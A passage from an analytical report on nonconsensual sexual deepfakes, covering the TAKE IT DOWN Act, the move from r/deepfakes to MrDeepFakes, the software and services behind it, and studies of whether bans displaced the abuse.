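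A European ban on AI "nudification" tools, which undress people in photographs, took effect on 2 December. Vergnolle doubts that another rule will help much while regulators do not enforce the existing ones. That seems right for X, but the Digital Services Act's strongest duties do not apply to small sites. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 such sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women and four men to sexual fakes. Only eight, all women, had images still online. Most of the other results were pages advertising a nudification tool beside a politician's portrait, or leftover search results, some of which pointed to a site that authorities had seized almost four months earlier. European privacy law gives people a right to have such results erased, but Shultz and colleagues note that each request covers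 only one address and one person.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The United States passed a law on nonconsensual intimate imagery in May 2025 that creates a criminal offense for individuals and imposes a duty on platforms.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone "knowingly" and without consent, whether the images are real or synthetic. This provision took effect as soon as the president signed the Act on 19 May 2025, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. For adult victims, the publisher must have intended or caused harm.

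A fake counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image. A defendant could therefore revive the 2018 argument about labels and say that a video marked as fake, or one with a box flickering around the face, would fool nobody. The crime also excludes what a person has voluntarily exposed in a commercial setting, so it probably does not protect the performer whose body appears in a face swap.

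Platforms had another year to prepare, until 19 May 2026. They must now offer a way to request removal, and take down the image and "known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, says that the duty covers websites and apps that provide a forum for user-generated content, and that each violation can cost $53,088.

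The main gain over the promises of 2018 is that a woman who gets no answer can now complain to a federal agency, instead of needing a reporter to write on her behalf. In 2018, Pornhub could have withdrawn its promise at any time, and nobody could have fined it for being slow. Even now, the duty to remove a video begins only when someone reports it, so it would have corrected only some of what went wrong that year.

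| What went wrong in 2018 | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Gfycat did not scan clips older than its detector | Nothing until someone sends a valid request |
| Gfycat accepted a new copy of a video it had just removed | Removal of known identical copies, with no clear duty to check later uploads |
| Pornhub left "deepfake" searchable | Nothing |
| Twitter and Gfycat acted after a reporter contacted them | A request process open to the person shown, and a 48-hour limit |

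The word "identical" may matter a good deal, because a platform could argue that a compressed or cropped copy is a different image. Motherboard's test used a new file of the same video. Forty-eight hours is also a long time on a large platform. The post of Taylor Swift that drew 45 million views came down after 17 hours, well inside the limit.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the Act for a different reason. It warned that the deadline would push platforms to remove lawful material without checking it, and that the Act does little to deter false requests. The 48-hour limit makes careful review difficult, especially for a small site, but wrongly rejecting a request usually harms the woman in the video more than wrongly accepting one harms the uploader.

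So far, the FTC has enforced the Take It Down Act against platforms mostly by sending letters. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reports that the agency sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X shortly before the deadline. It then warned 12 companies that offer AI image-editing tools that they appeared to have no proper removal process, according to GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement*. A removal process is of limited use against a tool that can make a replacement image in seconds. In September 2026, the agency was still asking the public for complaints in its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, and by early December it appears not to have fined any platform under the Act.

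## Where the makers and tools went, and whether the bans reduced the abuse

When Reddit closed r/deepfakes, its members lost their meeting place and most of their audience, but they kept their software, the photographs they had collected and the videos they had made. The bans may have reduced the abuse by leading many members to give up, or only moved it to other sites, which is called displacement. There is evidence of both, though the evidence from 2018 is limited.

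### A site of their own

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists places where makers of deepfakes have gathered, including Discord, Telegram, the anonymous message boards 4chan and 8chan, and Voat, a Reddit imitator with looser rules. The list has no dates, so it cannot show who went where in February 2018. Discord, at least, did not host them for long. When Timmerman and colleagues looked for active communities some years later, the Discord servers they found were only months old, and a member of one expected that "we'll get banned eventually".

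The most important new site was MrDeepFakes, whose oldest forum post dates from 15 February 2018, eight days after Reddit's ban. It had a section for watching videos and a forum where members asked for help, shared sets of photographs and requested new videos. The site combined functions that had been split among Reddit, Gfycat and Discord, and its owners wanted the material there.

The forum did not look secure at first. In August 2018 a member wrote there that the community had "lost a lot of its members" after the bans, and had just lost more because another deepfake site had closed. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a good part of the Reddit audience never moved to the forum.

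### Why the software survived

None of the five companies controlled the software. Programmers kept it on GitHub, a code-sharing site where developers of deepfake tools "found a home" for many years, according to *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024). One of the earliest face-swap programs was there. Anyone can copy a GitHub project and continue to develop it after its author stops.

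MrDeepFakes members came to prefer a program called DeepFaceLab. Its GitHub page linked to MrDeepFakes eight times and recommended the site for technical help. Timmerman and colleagues sampled 30 YouTube tutorials on making deepfakes and found that 17 linked to the GitHub page of DeepFaceLab or of its companion program for live video. Someone who wanted to put a friend's face into a film scene could therefore get from YouTube to a site for abusive pornography by following two links.

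*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepFaceLab's creator appeared to be an active member of the MrDeepFakes forum, with a "Developer" badge. It also reports that GitHub disabled the program's page for breaking its terms of service in August 2024, six and a half years after Reddit's ban. By then, forum members had linked to 141 GitHub projects, 13 of them copies of DeepFaceLab.

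Google had earlier restricted the makers' access to computing power. In May 2022 it barred people from training deepfakes on Colab, a service that provides powerful processors, some of them for free. Forum members soon complained of interruptions and began sharing ways around the ban. Han and colleagues still think that such changes make deepfakes more expensive to produce and may deter people with little money or skill. Their evidence is anecdotal, but the claim is plausible because a beginner without a suitable computer had few other free options.

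### Did banning the technical talk backfire?

Timmerman and colleagues argue that Reddit made a mistake by banning the videos and the technical talk together. In their view, this pushed both onto one site, where people who came to learn a skill met a market for abuse. They studied 1,256 threads from r/deepfakes and more than 26,000 posts from the MrDeepFakes forum up to August 2021. Technical help was the largest topic on both, accounting for 49.2 per cent of threads on r/deepfakes and 42 per cent on MrDeepFakes. Of the 742 threads on MrDeepFakes that requested a deepfake, 98.5 per cent were in the sections for sexual material.

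The forum posts give the argument some support. Members wrote that they expected mainstream platforms to remove any deepfake community, even a harmless one. Little help was available elsewhere, either. A search for DeepFaceLab on Stack Overflow, the main question-and-answer site for programmers, returned 15 questions, and only six had answers.

The dates fit this explanation less well. Reddit left r/FakeApp, its forum for help with the software, open until about 16 February, so people could still discuss the technique on Reddit after MrDeepFakes' forum was running. Reddit also never closed r/SFWdeepfakes, a forum for nonsexual swaps, and Timmerman and colleagues call for further research into why people with acceptable questions did not ask them there.

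Part of the answer may be that many of the questions came from people making pornography. Han and colleagues quote a forum member who complained that the team behind a rival program would not acknowledge sexual uses, whereas DeepFaceLab's developer had "no issues" with them. A forum limited to harmless swaps was of little use to someone making a pornographic video. If Reddit had kept all the technical threads on r/deepfakes, it would have continued to help people make the videos it had just banned.

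The argument is stronger for beginners with no interest in pornography, who had to visit an abusive site to get good advice. But there is no direct evidence that many of them became customers or makers there. About 78 per cent of MrDeepFakes posters wrote about only one kind of topic, so not many visibly moved from asking technical questions to requesting videos. Some may have watched the videos without posting about them.

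### A smaller forum and a growing site

From January 2020 to August 2021, the MrDeepFakes forum averaged 724.5 posts a month. Timmerman and colleagues put this at about 9.5 per cent of the activity on r/deepfakes at its peak in January 2018, which implies about 7,600 posts that month (724.5 ÷ 0.095). The real peak was probably higher, because the Reddit archive is incomplete.

The new forum was much smaller than the old one, but this does not mean that it caused a tenth of the harm. The press discovered FakeApp in January 2018, and posting might have fallen afterwards even without a ban. Posts also range from questions about graphics cards to requests that lead to new videos. Above all, the number of posts does not measure how many videos people made, how many others watched them or how many women they showed.

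When Han and colleagues collected their data in October and November 2023, the MrDeepFakes forum held 43,350 posts, about 17,000 more than Timmerman and colleagues had found 26 months earlier. That is an increase of roughly 660 posts a month, so unless members had deleted a great many posts, the forum was no busier than before. But video uploads had grown rapidly since 2021, and the site now held about 43,000 videos, which showed some 3,800 people and had more than 1.5 billion views. By July 2024 MrDeepFakes was among the 10,000 most popular websites in the world.

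Han and colleagues report relatively little engagement in the site's first few years. This is the best evidence that the bans reduced the abuse for a while, but it is not conclusive because the software was also harder to use then. The growth after 2021 coincided with a wider rise in public interest in deepfakes, which is also visible in Google searches.

Making deepfakes for pay also became more common on MrDeepFakes than it had been on r/deepfakes. Timmerman and colleagues found only 14 requests for paid videos in about two months of archived r/deepfakes posts, but 70 threads in MrDeepFakes' section for paid requests in August 2021 alone. That month may have been unusual, as Han and colleagues found only 830 paid requests on the whole forum two years later. Most bargaining was private, but in the 58 public posts that named a price, sellers asked an average of $87.50, with prices from $1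 to $1,500. Sellers could earn a badge by showing that they made their own videos, but the badge did not require the consent of the women in them.

Women made up 95.3 per cent of the 1,942 people who appeared most often. Most were actors or musicians, and about a third were American. MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrities and set minimum numbers of followers, such as 100,000 on Instagram, but 271 of these people fell far short, including 29 with no online presence that the researchers could find. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of whom had few followers. One man asked for a video of someone he described as his partner, and later thanked the seller for delivering it. The moderators who were supposed to enforce the celebrity rule sometimes sold videos themselves. r/deepfakes had also had a rule against using private people.

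### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes shut down in early May 2025. Its operators wrote in a notice that a "critical service provider" had "terminated service permanently" and that they had lost too much data to continue. They did not name the provider, and its identity remains unknown.

The US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, on 28 April, and many people saw a connection. Nobody has confirmed one, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) acknowledge in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. The president had not yet signed the Act, and its duties for platforms were still a year away, so it did not oblige a supplier to act, though a nervous company might have acted early. Journalists in Canada and Europe were also about to publish an investigation into who ran the site, and their enquiries are another possible cause.

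Whatever the reason, one supplier's decision closed a site that had survived seven years of hostile publicity. The closure also gave researchers a better chance to measure displacement than they had in 2018.

### Where the activity went in 2025

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three other sites that carry faked sexual images, 4chan and two pornography forums. They call the forums Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors to them. They treated the House vote and the closure as a single event because the two were only a week apart.

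To estimate what would have happened without the event, the researchers used a method called synthetic control. Each site has sections for ordinary pornography as well as sections for faked images. For each faked-image section, they looked for a weighted mix of ordinary sections whose weekly posts had risen and fallen in step with it before 28 April. They then followed the same mix through to the end of September to estimate how many posts the faked-image section would have had without the event. The estimated effect is the difference between that number and the actual number of posts. As a check, they repeated the procedure on the ordinary sections, where the event should have made no difference, to see whether the gap for the faked images was unusually large.

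The table gives the average weekly gaps that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report. The third column is a rough calculation from their totals.

| Section | Weekly posts above or below the estimate | Gap as a share of the section's average week | Did it stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737.1 | About 50% | Yes |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +102.7 | About 12% | Yes |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294.2 | About 33% | Largest of ten |
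| Website B, "Fakes" | +17.0 | About 8% | No |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −64.8 | About 14% | No |

4chan had so few comparable boards that even the largest of the ten gaps had a one-in-ten chance of being luck. Whatever caused the rise, the board's content is disturbing. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from it and found that 86.1 per cent asked for faked sexual images, mostly of private people whom the posters described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

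The two results for Website B that did not stand out are hard to interpret because users choose the labels there, and some may have stopped calling their pictures "fakes" or "celebrities" once a law was coming.

It is fairly clear that posting on these sites did not fall, but much less clear that the closure made it rise. On Website A the increase began in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Users may have been reacting to a 16 March deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act, or to early news of the American bill. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so its count after 28 April begins with a recovery from that outage. Better image generators could also have produced this pattern, because they would increase posts of faked images and leave ordinary pornography unchanged.

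The study also does not account for the activity lost when MrDeepFakes closed. If that site had been receiving 1,000 posts a week and the other sites together gained 600, the total would have fallen by 400 even though each of the others grew. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reply that each of the three sites saw more activity in a year than MrDeepFakes did in its lifetime. But their count for MrDeepFakes comes from Han and colleagues' data, which stop in November 2023, and they are comparing posts that are often still pictures with activity on a site that dealt mainly in videos.

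These results apply only partly to 2018. In 2025, former MrDeepFakes users could go to large sites that already had sections for faked images, but r/deepfakes members had no such sites in 2018. The subreddit's main replacement opened within about a week but took around three years to draw a large audience. Displacement was therefore probably slower and less complete in 2018, and the r/deepfakes ban probably prevented more abuse in its first years than the closure of MrDeepFakes did.

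### What the 2018 bans could not reach

Ding and colleagues divide the technology behind faked intimate images into 11 categories, which they group under five roles. The table applies these roles to the 2018 bans.

| Role | What the bans reached | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Discord's channel for sharing training pictures | FakeApp and similar programs, and the pictures members had saved |
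| Distribution | Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter | Sites that welcomed the videos |
| Discovery and community | r/deepfakes and the Discord server | Search engines, advertising and app stores |
| Infrastructure | Nothing | GitHub, web hosts and cloud computing |
| Payment | Nothing | Card companies and cryptocurrency |

The serious omissions were the software and the services that keep a website running, because the makers could use them to build MrDeepFakes. The other gaps did not matter yet, since few people were paying for deepfakes in February 2018, and nudification apps, which now depend on advertising and app stores, came later.

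Lawmakers have mostly left the same gaps. Ding and colleagues read 63 American state laws on faked intimate images and found that only five explicitly covered technology companies. The rest applied to people who make, request or share the images.

Some companies have since restricted the tools. In April 2025 Civitai, a site where people share models for generating images, banned models based on real people. Such a model can make any number of new pictures of one woman, so removing it can prevent future images. But 404 Media found that users had saved more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found a brief rise in talk of such tools on 4chan in July and August 2025 and suggest that Civitai's removals may have caused it. Their data begin in June, after the ban, so they cannot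 compare discussion before and after it. Civitai also announced the ban five days before the House vote, so the ban is another possible reason for the increase in requests that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found on 4chan.

In June 2026 the US government seized the domain names of two sites that published sexual deepfakes of famous women, using the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reports that French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on one of them. That is more than three times as many people as Han and colleagues found on MrDeepFakes, although most of the material was still pictures. Police in Nice arrested the man accused of running the site and found about $64,000 in cryptocurrency, which they believe came from advertising. The seizure did not affect the software used to make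 the images, and a site can return under a new name if its operator is free to rebuild it. In 2018 the platforms could close an operator's accounts but could not stop him from opening his own site.
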